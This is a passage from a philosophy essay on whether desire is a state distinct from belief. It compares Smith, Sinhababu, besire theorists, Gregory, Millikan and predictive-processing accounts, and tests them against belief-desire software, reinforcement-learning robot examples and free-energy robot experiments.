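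Bromwich attacks the third step, asking why desire should be the only state that the world must fit. Smith answers that a belief that also had desire's direction of fit would be "plain incoherent", because the same perception would make it both lapse and endure. This answer relies on his disputed definition of direction of fit. Bromwich replies that the two roles may involve different contents. Her belief that adultery is wrong would lapse if she found a decisive reason against that belief, but it disposes her to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong.

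That reply answers the charge of incoherence, so Smith has to argue instead that no such states in fact exist. If a moral judgement and the motivation to act on it were one state, neither could survive without the other, but Smith says depression can remove people's motivation while leaving their moral outlook intact. Bromwich objects that he merely asserts this, and cites clinical studies in which depressed people also think irrationally and see themselves and their future too negatively. These findings weaken Smith's example, but they do not show that a depressed man has stopped believing he ought to ring his mother. Seeing himself too negatively might even strengthen his belief that he is failing her.

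David Lewis's formal argument that desires are not beliefs about what is good also supports the Humean view. But even if Smith is right about all three steps, they don't settle where desires come from. May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, agrees that nobody acts intentionally without a desire to do so, but thinks a belief about what is right can create that desire without an earlier one. Smith accepts that this is possible.

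### Sinhababu's two theses

Sinhababu therefore defends a stronger position, which adds a thesis about reasoning to the thesis about action. Sinhababu (2018), in *Précis of Humean Nature*, states the two as follows:

- **Action:** someone is motivated to do A if and only if she combines a desire for some end E with a belief that doing A can make E more likely.
- **Reasoning:** reasoning creates a desire for M if and only if it combines a desire for E with a belief that M would make E more likely. It removes a desire for M if and only if it removes such a combination.

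Sydney wants a beer and believes that going to the shop will make her more likely to get one, so she comes to want to go to the shop. If she learns that the shop is closed, she stops wanting to go there but still wants a beer. Sinhababu objects that Smith's version, in which beliefs about what is rational can create and remove desires, would make the passions the slaves of reason.

The theory would be empty if "desire" meant whatever motivates people. Sinhababu avoids this by listing other effects of desire. Desire makes the prospect of success pleasant and the prospect of failure unpleasant, and it draws attention to whatever a person associates with its object. Vivid images of the object make these effects stronger. Desire has two forms. Positive desire brings delight or disappointment, and aversion brings relief or anxiety. A state that moved people to act without any of these effects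 would count against the theory.

Acting from duty looks like acting without a desire. Suppose a teacher has promised to return his students' papers in the morning, and friends invite him to a party. He stays in to mark the papers and says he is doing what he has to do, not what he wants. Sinhababu explains the teacher's choice by an aversion to breaking promises. The party seems exciting, but the thought of facing the students without their papers makes him anxious, and he would feel relieved if someone released him from the promise.

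But a more reliable teacher might never consider breaking the promise, and feel very little. Hume's general answer to such cases was that people mistake calm desires for reason because they barely feel them. Sinhababu adds an explanation of why some desires are calm. Moral wrongness is too abstract to picture vividly, and a reliable person does not spend time imagining that he has failed. If someone offered Sinhababu's family $100 for him to jump from a fourth-floor window, he would refuse without picturing the fall. If a billionaire instead offered $100 million to Doctors Without Borders, Sinhababu would have to think about it, and the same aversion to dying that made him refuse the first offer would become intense.

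Sinhababu's opponents could say that a belief about duty produces all these feelings. He replies that they already need aversion to explain why someone surrounded by bees feels anxious and moves away. Aversion can also explain motivation by duty, he argues, so there is no need to suppose that moral beliefs have a separate power to motivate.

May doubts that simplicity counts for much in psychology, where researchers have divided memory into several kinds. He also points out that his view adds no new kind of mental state, only a step from a belief to a desire. His main argument concerns a case from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Roberta sees a film about the plight of textile workers, comes to believe that she ought to help, and gives up several hours a week to promote a boycott. Sinhababu takes her shock and dismay at the film as evidence that she was already averse to suffering. May thinks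 that the Humean has to read this earlier desire into the story, whereas people ordinarily explain such actions by the belief alone. He cites about 35 million search results for phrases like "because she thought it was the right thing to do", compared with 4.5 million for phrases about wanting to do the right thing.

The numbers are weak evidence, because people often leave out half of an explanation. Davidson's example is a sailor who says he is easing the jib because he thinks that will stop the main from backing. His listeners don't need to be told that he also wants to stop it. Still, May is right that Sinhababu has to show an earlier desire in every case of this kind, and not every case involves shock at a film.

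Much of Sinhababu's evidence consists of feelings, which are of little use in deciding which states an artificial agent has. But the agent's builders can choose whether to give it separate states for belief and desire.

### Machines with the split built in

Programmers have built belief-desire-intention software since the 1980s, for tasks such as fault diagnosis and air-traffic scheduling. Such a program keeps a store of beliefs, a separate store of goals, and a library of plans, each marked with the goal it serves and the conditions under which it applies. On each cycle the program updates its beliefs from its sensors, looks for plans that serve a current goal and apply in the circumstances, commits to one and carries out its next step. If a delivery robot finds a door locked, it deletes the belief that the door is open and looks for another plan, but it keeps the parcel's destination in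 its store of goals, which is the pattern Smith describes.

The program's "intention" is the plan it has committed to. The design departs from the simple Humean picture by drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treats intention as a third kind of state alongside belief and desire. Bratman asks, for instance, why intending to go to the library leads a person to work out how to get there. Sinhababu, whose theory covers only human beings, answers that intentions consist of desires and beliefs, and that the desire directs the person's attention to routes.

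In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a more recent design, the agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent records what it observes as sentences in a "memory stream". A language model scores the memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. The agent's goals come from sentences in its initial description. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, met and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take the stored observations as the best candidates for beliefs and the stored goals as the best candidates for desires. They note that the agents also use their goals to decide which new observations to attend to, which is one of the effects Sinhababu lists.

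One could test whether the goal text and the memory text do separate jobs by changing the agent's goal from a party to a chess tournament and leaving its memories unchanged. If they do, the agent should use what it knows about the residents to recruit players. But it might keep planning the party, because its memories are full of invitations and the model continues the pattern. In that case, text that was supposed to hold only beliefs would also have preserved the old goal. The experiment would not show whether the network inside the agent has separate belief and desire states.

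The same test is easier to follow in a small planner, built like the maze-solver that keeps a map and a separate list of rewards. Suppose a robot starts from a charging point on a circular corridor 15 steps round. Its table of routes looks like this:

| First move | Steps to west room | Steps to east room |
|---|---:|---:|
| Left | 3 | 11 |
| Right | 12 | 4 |

Its table of prizes gives 10 for reaching the west room and 0 for the east room. The robot discounts the prize by a factor of 0.9 for each step, as in the maze, and takes the direction with the higher score. Left scores $10 \times 0.9^3 = 7.29$ and right scores $10 \times 0.9^{12} = 2.82$, so it goes left.

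Suppose an engineer moves the prize of 10 to the east room. Left now scores 3.14 and right scores 6.56, so the robot goes right on its next trip, although no entry in the table of routes has changed. If building work then adds ten steps to the right-hand route to the east room, the engineer changes that distance in the table from 4 to 14 and leaves the prize where it is. The score for going right falls to 2.29, so the robot goes left to the same prize.

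By contrast, a robot with only one table stores a single number for each direction. While the prize was in the west room, it learned 7.29 for left and 2.82 for right. After each trip, it moves the number for the direction it took halfway towards the score it got. When the prize moves, this robot still goes left, passes the west room and reaches the prize after 11 steps, for a score of 3.14. Its number for left falls to 5.21, then to 4.18, and keeps approaching 3.14, which is still higher than the 2.82 for right. The robot will therefore keep taking the longer route unless it sometimes tries a direction at random.

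Keeping the two kinds of information separate is useful because the first robot can use all its information about the corridor for any new goal. Both robots go left every time as long as the prize stays in the west room, but an experimenter can test for the separation by changing one table and checking whether the robot uses the other correctly.

But separate tables are not always a belief and a desire. Suppose the prize is a parcel, and the robot rewrites its table of prizes whenever its camera shows that the parcel has moved. The table then works like the detective's record, and a Humean should say that the robot has changed its belief about where the parcel is. The desire would be whatever makes the robot go after parcels. To change that, the engineer has to change what counts as a prize, for example by giving 10 for empty boxes and 0 for parcels.

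The first robot also doesn't show that every agent must be built this way. The second robot reaches its prize too, although the number 7.29 combines how far away the room is with how much it is worth. Humeans who think their theory applies to every possible agent must either deny that this robot acts or find a belief and a desire in it. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definitions, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, make the second option possible because they define belief and desire together, by how an agent is disposed to act, and require no particular internal structure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that on such a theory even a simple reinforcement-learning agent could have beliefs, if it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goal. The second robot responds badly when the prize moves, so it is at best a borderline case. Even if it does have a belief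 and a desire, an engineer could not revise one without the other by changing an entry in its table.

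## The anti-Humean view: states that both describe and motivate

Suppose a man believes that he ought to ring his mother, and he rings her. A Humean will look for a separate desire, perhaps to be a good son or to avoid feeling guilty. Anti-Humeans think the explanation can do without one, but they make at least four different claims about what takes its place:

- Thomas Nagel and John McDowell hold that his belief can move him by itself. To add that he wanted to ring her is only to say that he was moved.
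- Defenders of besires, such as Margaret Little, hold that judging that he ought to ring and being moved to ring can be one state.
- Alex Gregory holds that wanting to ring her is the same thing as believing that he has a reason to.
- David Velleman and Kieran Setiya hold that intending to ring her is believing that he will, where the belief helps to make itself true.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, hope might be a besire without being a belief about reasons. A Humean could also accept that intentions are beliefs, if a desire always helps to produce them.

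### Beliefs that move people by themselves

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel accepted that anyone who acts for a reason wants to do what he does, but denied that the desire must help to explain the action. In a passage that Bromwich quotes, he writes that having the desire "simply follows from the fact that these considerations motivate me". The man's belief that his mother is lonely moves him to ring, and we then credit him with a desire to ring. On May's account, by contrast, the belief produces a real desire, which then helps to cause the call. May (2012) points out in *Moral judgment and motivation* that brain research might show that a desire precedes every normal action, and that many anti-Humeans could accept this. To count against them, the research would also have to show that the desire comes before the moral belief.

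McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) begins with reasons for agreeing with Socrates that virtue is knowledge. On this view, a kind person at a party sees that a shy guest needs company, and seeing the situation that way is enough to move her. Sinhababu, in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, answers that desire directs her attention, so that moral reasons stand out to a virtuous person as food does to a hungry one. Both accounts explain why she notices the guest. A harder case for McDowell is a confidence trickster who notices lonely people just as quickly but wants their money. McDowell has to say that the trickster doesn't see quite what the kind person sees, and it is hard to say what he misses without mentioning that he doesn't care.

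Jonathan Dancy goes further and says that facts, not states of mind, usually move people. Zangwill (2008), in *The indifference argument*, objects that mistaken judgements move people just as well as correct ones. If the man rings because he wrongly thinks it is his mother's birthday, there is no such fact to move him.

Bromwich makes the boldest claim, that every belief can motivate without a separate desire. In her non-moral example, David believes that the knives and forks are on the table, and when Carole asks him whether they are, he says "Yes". Bromwich argues that, other things being equal, nobody can believe something and fail to say yes when asked whether it is true. A desire to give Carole the silent treatment may block David's answer, but it does not follow that he needs a desire to be honest in order to answer when nothing blocks him.

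A Humean can also explain David's answer, by a desire to tell the truth or to cooperate, so Bromwich looks for cases that would decide between the two views. Suppose David hears the question, knows the answer and says nothing. The Humean could say that he had no relevant desire, but this sounds odd because we expect that he wanted something that kept him quiet. The Humean might reply that people always have a background desire to cooperate in conversation. Bromwich doubts that this is true of a three-year-old who admits to having jam on her hands. But the child could have a much simpler desire, such as to respond when her father speaks to her, which requires no idea of honesty.

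Bromwich also appeals to the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people who hold inconsistent beliefs feel discomfort and try to reduce it. This is weak support for her view, because Festinger compared the effort to reduce dissonance with the effort to reduce hunger or thirst, and a Humean would say that all three involve an aversion.

### Besires

According to Edwards's *The Many Faces of Besire Theory* (2011), philosophers introduced besires to solve a problem about moral judgement. If moral judgements are beliefs, it is hard to see why they move people, and if they are desires, it is hard to see how they can be objective. Besires, which Altham named in a 1986 essay, would be true or false, as beliefs are, and would also move people, as desires do.

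Little describes a besire as a believing attitude towards one proposition and a desiring attitude towards another. Bromwich used this separation of contents against Smith's charge of incoherence. Park's *Against a Besire Theory of Moral Judgment* (2013) gives an example in which a besire represents saving a drowning child as right and moves the person who has it to save the child.

Simon Blackburn objected in *Ruling Passions* (1998) that besires would rule out an ordinary kind of moral criticism. For example, when boys at a boarding school tease a shy newcomer, we want to be able to say that they see his shyness clearly but react to it wrongly. If seeing and reacting are one state, we can apparently say only that they failed to see what kinder boys see. Edwards replies that a single state can have parts we can tell apart, so a teacher could ask the boys what they noticed and then discuss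 how they responded.

Hope is another candidate besides moral judgement. *A State of Besire* argues that hope is a besire, and that it is more than a belief plus a desire. Suppose Vera and Alex each receive a lottery ticket. Both would like to win and think it possible but unlikely. Alex keeps imagining what he would buy and looks forward to the draw, while Vera refuses to get her hopes up. They seem to share a belief and a desire, yet only Alex hopes to win. A Humean need not accept that hope is a besire. On Sinhababu's theory, vivid images strengthen the effects of an ordinary desire, so Alex may differ from Vera only in what he pictures and attends to.

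### What depression shows

Smith's example of the depressed man, who still believes he ought to ring his mother but has no inclination to, is also meant to show that besires do not exist. In a paper that Edwards quotes, Zangwill says a besire is not supposed to be a sum of two states, each of which could occur without the other. If the man's belief survives without the motive, he seems to have had two states all along.

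The depressed man shows that the belief can exist without the motive in some minds, but not that the two are separate states in everyone who has both. Similarly, the fact that some cameras can't make phone calls doesn't show that a phone with a camera is two devices. A defender of besires can say that the depressed man now has an ordinary belief where he used to have a besire. This reply suits the virtue theorists whom Little was defending, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Motivation* mentions, because they can limit their claim to virtuous people.

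The reply is more convincing about two people than about one man before and after he becomes depressed. He still remembers the same facts about his mother and gives the same reasons for ringing her. The simplest description is that he kept the belief and lost something else. Sergio Tenenbaum resists this description. In a passage Park quotes, he says that on the besire theorist's view, people who are not moved by a moral belief have not fully grasped its content. Park asks what such people have, if not a belief, when they sincerely say they believe it is moral to save a drowning child. Tenenbaum would need evidence, other than their lack of motivation, that these people lack understanding.

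Park's argument uses thirst instead of depression. You are thirsty and believe there is water in the fridge, so you want to open it. Then you notice a bottle on the table and drink from that. You no longer want to open the fridge, but you still believe there is water in it. This is a good argument that this belief and this desire are distinct. It has less force against someone who says only moral judgements are besires. It also doesn't refute Bromwich. The only action her argument needs is that you would say yes if somebody asked whether there was water in the fridge, and Park grants that you still would.

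Zangwill thinks that critics of motivating beliefs have mostly used the wrong examples. Defenders of such beliefs can reply that moral judgements move people in so far as they are rational, and he grants that this answers some of the critics' arguments. His own argument therefore uses people who are not irrational. If moral beliefs motivate by themselves, he argues, a person's degree of belief should determine the strength of the accompanying desire. Two people who are both 90 per cent sure that they ought to give to charity should want to give equally strongly, even if one has a stronger desire to keep the money.

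But motivation seems to vary while the belief stays the same. Edwards illustrates this with John, who sees a billboard about poverty in Haiti on Tuesday and decides that he ought to give money to Oxfam. He is eager to give but can't, because his phone battery is dead. On Wednesday he is just as sure that he ought to give, but he hardly feels moved to. According to Zangwill, this happens because moral beliefs motivate only together with a separate desire, which can grow or fade independently of the belief.

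Park defends besires by suggesting that one could have both a degree of confidence and a strength of motivation, and that only the strength has changed in such cases. Edwards adds that some kinds of besire might motivate only in some circumstances. These replies make the theory consistent with John's behaviour, but they make it much less interesting. If confidence and strength can vary separately, with different causes, a defender needs a further reason to say they belong to one state.

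### Desires as beliefs about reasons

Gregory, in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, gives a different answer to the problem of depression. On his view, to desire to do something is to believe that you have a normative reason to do it, meaning that something counts in its favour. The reason need not be moral. His book *Desire as Belief* (2021) defends the view at greater length.

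Gregory distinguishes desire from motivation. Desires have the power to motivate but don't always do so, just as beer has the power to make people drunk but doesn't always do so. The depressed man still believes that he has a reason to ring his mother, so on this view he still wants to ring her but has lost the motivation. Many depressed people would probably agree, since part of what distresses them is that they can't bring themselves to do things they want to do.

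Gregory therefore accepts the Humean claim that only desires motivate, and denies only that desires are separate from beliefs. His theory also explains why desires respond to evidence. If someone offers you a spare plane ticket to China, you find out whether you want it by thinking about the food, the sights and the weather. Other people's reports can also affect what you want. Gregory saw a trailer that made *The King's Speech* look extremely dull, but came to want to see it because reviews and friends said it was excellent. The film still looked dull to him, so he uses this case against the view that a desire is only an appearance that something is good.

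The most familiar objection is that people want to do things they see no reason to do. Gregory considers Amy, a heroin addict who craves the drug but believes she has very little reason to take it. He suggests that a weak desire may be motivating her far more strongly than it should, or that she is acting on a compulsion rather than a desire, or both. He also allows that animals might have only drives, but leaves open that a cat has a minimal grasp of reasons.

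Davidson's man with a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint is a more difficult case, because he sees nothing at all in favour of drinking it. Gregory could say that the man secretly thinks there is something to be said for it, or that his urge is not a desire. Smith thinks that especially perverse people are moved by considerations that seem to them to count against what they do. If Gregory classifies every such motive as a compulsion or drive, his theory will be safe from counterexamples, but it will no longer cover everything that moves people to act. (He also sets aside David Lewis's formal argument against the view that desires are beliefs.)

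### Intentions as beliefs

Cognitivists about intention hold that intending to do something involves believing that you will do it. In *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, Clark sets out their main argument, which is that people know, at least to some extent, what they are doing intentionally. In an example of Setiya's, a man hums Beethoven's Ninth and drives his wife crazy. If he has no idea that his humming has this effect, he is not driving her crazy intentionally. Similarly, if you are about to open a door and don't know that there is a cat behind it, you may let the cat out, but you don't intend to.

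Velleman and Setiya conclude that the intention is itself a belief. It is an unusual belief because the believer forms it by making up her mind, not by looking for signs of what she will do, and it then helps to bring about what it represents. But a belief can make itself true without being an intention. A nervous speaker may be sure that she is going to blush, and blush for that reason, without intending to. Velleman's *Practical Reflection* (1989) therefore adds that an intention is an expectation motivated by a desire for it to come true. With that addition, the theory no longer conflicts with the Humean claim that action requires a desire.

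Clark accepts that intending requires a belief but denies that the intention is the belief. He points out that a planet must orbit a star, but it does not follow that the star is the planet or a part of it. If you intend to sleep in the parlour and end up in the attic, your belief that you would sleep in the parlour was false, but your intention was unfulfilled, not false.

He also uses Sarah Paul's example of Anna, who decides to end a love affair. She has no doubt that she will, but anyone who knew her feelings well would see that she was never going to try. Clark concludes that Anna has the belief without the intention. A cognitivist might say that she hasn't really decided, but Clark replies that she still thinks she will end the affair and will turn out to be mistaken. The example is convincing if her confidence is as complete as he says. It suggests that an intention needs something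 that moves the person as well as a belief about what she will do.

### Animal signals and pushmi-pullyu representations

Millikan starts with simple animals. When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks come to eat. The call describes the situation, because it can do its job only if there is food there. It also directs the chicks, because its function is to bring them to the food. Millikan names such signals "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

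Millikan thinks it is reasonable to assume that the call leads directly to the chicks' action, rather than producing a belief that food is nearby, which then combines with a desire to eat. On her view, using a pure belief or a pure desire takes more advanced machinery than using a signal that does both jobs. A creature that stores facts it has no present use for, or goals it does not yet know how to reach, must be able to combine facts and goals by reasoning. Millikan can therefore count the chick as having one state without relying on the two roles always occurring together, because the chick has no way of using the description without the direction.

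Honeybees are a less clear case. A bee's dance shows other bees where nectar is and sends them there, but there is evidence that it works by adding a mark to a map in the watching bee's head. Millikan notes that bees do not respond to a dance that places nectar where they know from experience there is a large body of water. She still counts the mark as pushmi-pullyu, assuming that bees use it only to fly to the nectar. If they also used such marks as landmarks on other journeys, they would be using the description separately from the instruction.

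She suggests that some human states, including intentions, work in the same way. If your brain already represents what you are going to do in order to guide your actions, making a copy for planning the rest of the day would be wasteful, since the same representation can do both jobs. An intention describes the same action it directs, whereas the hen's call describes food and directs the chicks to come.

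In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that Millikan's theory of content, combined with her claim about simple signals, implies that every representation is pushmi-pullyu. That would be a serious problem for Millikan, because Sydney's belief about the fridge would then direct as well as describe, and the contrast with the chicks would disappear. Artiga's argument would not affect the more modest observation that chicks, unlike people, may be unable to use the information in a call for any other purpose.

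### A learned action value

Reinforcement learning provides an illustration of a state that is hard to divide. The numbers that the corridor robot with only one table stored for left and right are action values, or estimates of the total reward that will follow from an action. Suppose another such robot can look for a prize in a cupboard or in a drawer. It has learned a value of 0.6 for opening the cupboard and 0.3 for opening the drawer, and it always takes the action with the higher value. The 0.6 could come from a prize worth 1 that was there on 60 per cent of its visits, or from a prize worth 0.6 that was there every time:

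$$0.6 \times 1 = 1 \times 0.6 = 0.6$$

The robot behaves the same way in both cases, and nobody can tell from the number which history produced it. Suppose someone now makes sure the cupboard always contains a prize of the usual kind. The right value rises to 1 in one case and stays at 0.6 in the other. The robot can't work out which value is right from what it has stored, so it has to keep opening the cupboard to find out.

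If someone moves the prize to another room, the value stays at 0.6 until the robot next opens the cupboard, and then falls gradually over repeated visits. The corridor robot's numbers were just as slow to change.

The value is plausibly a besire, because it changes to match the rewards, as a belief should, and also determines what the robot does. It represents how much reward opening the cupboard brings and directs the robot to open it, so its two contents are different, as they are in Little's besires and the hen's call.

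The robot's value of 0.6 can be a single state even if, as a Humean might say, it only summarises the chance of a prize and what the prize is worth. The robot has never stored these two facts about the cupboard separately. Park's thirst example shows how this differs from having a separate belief and desire. Suppose the prize is a drink and the robot has just had enough to drink elsewhere. A thirsty person who had just drunk enough would lose the desire and keep the belief. The robot's value is still 0.6, so it goes to the cupboard anyway. If drinks are now worth nothing to it, repeated visits will lower the value, but the robot will then also have lost its only record that the cupboard was a good place to find a drink.

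A better objection is that the number is just a belief about reward, and that the desire lies in the rule that picks the highest value. If an engineer reversed the rule, the same 0.6 would keep the robot away from the cupboard. If she only printed the values in a report, they would not move the robot at all. So the number directs the robot only because of how the rest of the system uses it. But the hen's call also does nothing unless chicks respond to it, so this does not clearly distinguish the number from the call.

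Ward (2026) proposes a stricter test for whether a state directs: the state must help bring about an outcome without being tied to any particular behaviour. A stored goal of getting the drink would pass, because the robot could use it to find another way to get the drink if the cupboard were locked. The value of 0.6 is attached to opening the cupboard and can't guide the robot to do anything else, so by Ward's standard it looks more like the strength of a habit than a desire. On Millikan's less strict account, the value would probably be a pushmi-pullyu state if training gave it the right kind of history. On either account, the robot doesn't have one state that is a belief about where the drink is and another that is a desire for it.

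## The predictive-processing view: desires as predictions

Defenders of besires usually claim only that some mental states both describe and motivate. The best-known form of predictive processing goes further and replaces all beliefs and desires with predictions. On this theory, Sydney goes to the fridge because her brain predicts that she will be drinking a beer, and fetching one makes the prediction come true.

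Dewhurst (2017), in *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, explains that, on this theory, the brain starts with a model of the world, uses it to predict sensory signals, and compares the predictions with the signals that arrive. This reverses the usual account of perception, in which the brain builds a picture of the world from raw signals. The model has many layers. Each predicts the activity of the layer below, and the lowest predicts the input from the senses. The difference between prediction and input is the prediction error, and the brain's overall aim is to keep it small.

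### Two ways to reduce an error

Suppose Sydney reaches into the fridge expecting to feel a bottle but feels a milk carton. She can conclude that she is touching milk, or she can move her hand until she feels a bottle. Changing the prediction to match the world is called perceptual inference, and changing the world to match the prediction is called active inference.

Active inference is also supposed to explain how people move. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) illustrate the proposal in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* with a hand reaching for a mug. The brain predicts that the hand is already at the mug. The hand is not there yet, so the signals from the arm do not match the prediction, and reflexes move the arm until they do.

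The route a system takes depends on precision, the weight it gives to a prediction or an observation when the two conflict. For example, a robot designed to shake hands starts with an expectation of how a handshake goes, and a single setting determines how far it updates this expectation when its partner does something else. The setting ranges from never updating, which makes the robot's handshake firm and forceful, to updating completely, which lets the partner move the robot's arm.

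Suppose the robot expects the two hands to rise 10 centimetres, but its partner lifts them only 4. If the prediction has weight $w_p$ and the observation has weight $w_o$, the revised prediction is

$$\frac{w_p \times 10 + w_o \times 4}{w_p + w_o}$$

With weights of 9 and 1, the new prediction is 9.4 centimetres, and the robot pulls hard to reach it. If the weights are swapped, the prediction is 4.6 centimetres and the robot hardly pulls.

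A laboratory in Okinawa has tested real robots that work in a similar way. Sawada, Ohata and Tani (2023), in *Human-Robot Kinaesthetic Interaction Based on Free Energy Principle*, trained a network to move a humanoid robot's arms through four repeating patterns. The network predicted the next joint angles and the robot moved towards them, while an experimenter held its arms and tried to steer it into a different pattern. The network continually adjusted its internal state to minimise

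$$F = E + wD$$

Here $E$ is the network's error in reproducing the joint angles it has just sensed, $D$ measures how far its state departs from what it learned to expect, and $w$ is the setting. A large $w$ penalizes departures heavily, so the network keeps to its own pattern. The experimenter needed more force when $w$ was 0.1 than when it was 0.01. Above 0.1, the robot resisted so strongly that the experimenter just followed it. The robot's training also mattered. Even with $w$ at 0.01, the experimenter succeeded in only 24 of 30 attempts to make it switch between patterns in an order it had not encountered in training.

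In a later version, the robot changes the setting itself. Oyama, Sawada and Tani (2026), in *Predictive-Coding-Based Autonomous Regulation of Internally Generated and Externally Coupled Processing*, gave it a rule that tends to lower $w$ when recent errors have been large and raise it again when they become small. When a person guided the robot through one fixed pattern at a time, its estimate of the conflicting force at its joints averaged 6.86 newton metres at the high setting and 3.57 at the low one. The earlier experiment is cleaner evidence for the effect of the setting, because here the robot switched to the low setting only after errors had built up. The rule makes the robot yield when it repeatedly fails to move as it predicted. This is sensible for a dancing partner, but yielding in the same way would be disastrous for a thirsty animal that kept failing to find water.

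Once the setting is turned, the robot's expectation resembles a desire because it both resists revision and drives the motors. Resistance to revision alone does not make an expectation a desire. Fred stays sure that it will not rain even when he sees black clouds, but he does nothing to keep the rain away.

### One construct for both roles

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark (not the Clark who denies that intentions are beliefs) think that predictions of this kind can play every role that desires play. In a paper that Yon and colleagues quote, Friston, Clark and Sander Van de Cruys write that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry later, and so expects itself to press. Friston calls the result a "desert landscape" because it has no separate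 drives, goals or rewards.

Clark's defence of the view, *Beyond desire?* (2019), describes desires as webs of prior "beliefs" that shape predictions, some of which are positioned to bring about actions. A single construct therefore plays the roles of both belief and desire. Dewhurst reports that Clark compares such predictions to Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations. However, the hen's food call in Millikan's example always both describes food and summons the chicks, whereas a change in precision can turn a prediction that drives action into one that is revised to fit the evidence.

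The view is attractive because it is simple. If it is right, one process explains seeing a bottle, reaching for it and wanting what is in it. Humeans object that the view is simple because it leaves out something the explanation needs.

### The dark room

If brains aim only to reduce prediction error, people should seek out surroundings that are easy to predict. A dark, silent room would be ideal, because predictions of darkness and silence there would always be right. Yet people leave such rooms. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, considers this a serious problem. Klein notes that the mathematician David Mumford made a related point in 1992, though not as an objection, when he compared the perfect prediction that the cortex seems to strive for with Nirvana, where nothing is surprising.

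The usual reply is that human brains predict a full stomach, enough water and a body temperature of about 37°C, and do not expect to be in dark rooms. Anyone who stays in the dark long enough gets hungry, which produces a prediction error that they can remove by going out to eat.

But a hungry person could also remove the prediction error by learning to expect hunger. *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (2015) describes this worry using the example of a person drawn to dark corners, where predictions of "darkness and silence and lack of food" all come true. The reply therefore works only if the prediction of a full stomach persists despite evidence that the stomach is empty.

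It also leaves out people who are warm and well fed but still go out to see what is happening. *The Problems with Prediction* treats exploration separately from the question of which surroundings a creature will seek. In *A nice surprise?* (Clark 2018), Clark agrees that minimising long-term prediction error is not enough to explain people's appetite for novelty. He adds the built-in structure of the species, the search for information, and cultural practices. These additions may well explain why people leave the room, but a Humean will say that a built-in expectation of food that hunger cannot revise is a desire for food.

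### Choosing, and learning what to choose

Sydney could walk to the shop for a beer or stay at home and make tea. On a Humean account, she can compare how much she wants each drink and how likely she is to get it. A theory that has only predictions seems to need a list of predictions about what she does in each possible situation, such as that she makes tea when it is raining and the shop is about to close. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) reports Klein's objection that such lists soon become unmanageable.

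They also consider a donkey exactly halfway between two equally good bales of hay. If both predictions have the same precision, nothing seems to favour either. This is less of a problem for predictive processing in particular than they suggest, because two equally strong desires would not break the tie either. The case mainly supports views like Bratman's, on which intentions are a third kind of state.

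Learning only from errors can also be slow. Klein (2020), in the unpublished letter *Predictive Processing*, points out that such a system may need many attempts to find an answer, as when a parent offers a fussy toddler kiwi, toast and Vegemite in turn and hears only "no". That is too slow for responding to an approaching lion. A more detailed error signal would speed up learning, but it could end up carrying as much information as the original input, and the theory would then lose the efficiency that made it attractive.

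Klein (2021), in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding*, turns the problem of stubborn predictions into a dilemma, which Junker and colleagues set out. Predictions that drive action must resist revision, but learning what is worth having requires them to be open to it. Suppose a woman's brain predicts that she drinks water when she is thirsty. To make her drink, this prediction must survive long periods of thirst without water. Otherwise she could get rid of the error by concluding that she is someone who goes thirsty. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, the prediction should change.

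One could add a condition, so that she predicts she will drink water unless it is contaminated. But she would also need conditions for sea water, other people's water and countless other cases, and it is implausible that people are born with all of them. Klein thinks a Humean can explain the case more easily, because the woman can come to prefer bottled drinks without changing her other beliefs.

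The contaminated water is not the best example for Klein's purpose. The woman presumably still wants to quench her thirst without falling ill, and has learned only that this water is a bad means. A predictive theorist could explain this with a fixed high-level prediction of being healthy and not thirsty, and revisable lower-level predictions about particular drinks. The dilemma is harder to escape when someone's tastes change, as when a man tries his first olive and loves it, because he has not discovered a better means to something he already expected.

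### Perceiving and wanting at the same time

Yon and colleagues argue that a single prediction cannot be a belief and a desire at the same time. Precision is zero-sum in these models, because giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it. The prediction that Sydney's hand is at the mug can move her hand only if her brain gives less weight to the signals showing that the hand is still by her side. So while she is reaching, the prediction cannot also track where her hand is.

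Yet people do keep track of where their hand is. In reaching experiments, they correct the movement part way through when something unexpected disturbs it. A predictive theorist can naturally answer that Sydney has two predictions, one about where her hand is and another about where it will be, but this gives up the claim that a single state is both belief and desire. Yon and colleagues note that some newer models do separate predictions about the world from predictions about possible actions. They would welcome calling these beliefs and desires, though the theory would then lose some of the unity it promised.

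They also cite drug addiction, in which people can feel a strong compulsion to take a drug they expect to be unrewarding. Similarly, some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have urges to do things that they believe will have no effect. These cases show that people can be driven to act without expecting a good result. But the drive could be a very precise prediction of taking the drug, alongside a separate prediction that it won't be pleasant, so the cases don't quite show that the drive is a different kind of state. *Born to Act* explains desire as active inference and applies the account to obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression, which it treats as malfunctions of desire and of deferred action. It accepts the consequence that people subjectively desire such conditions despite the suffering, a description many patients would presumably reject.

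### Optimistic and preference versions

Junker and colleagues argue that only one of the two main versions of predictive processing excludes desires. Both sides in these disputes usually assume that predictive processing in general excludes them.

In the optimistic version, favourable expectations drive action. A creature persistently predicts food, warmth and water, and acts to make those predictions true. In a 2009 simulation, Friston and his co-workers showed an agent the correct sequence of movements without letting it intervene. Once it had learned to expect that sequence, they let it act, and it produced the sequence itself. This version is anti-Humean because it reduces every mental state to predictions of different precision, and it faces Klein's dilemma directly.

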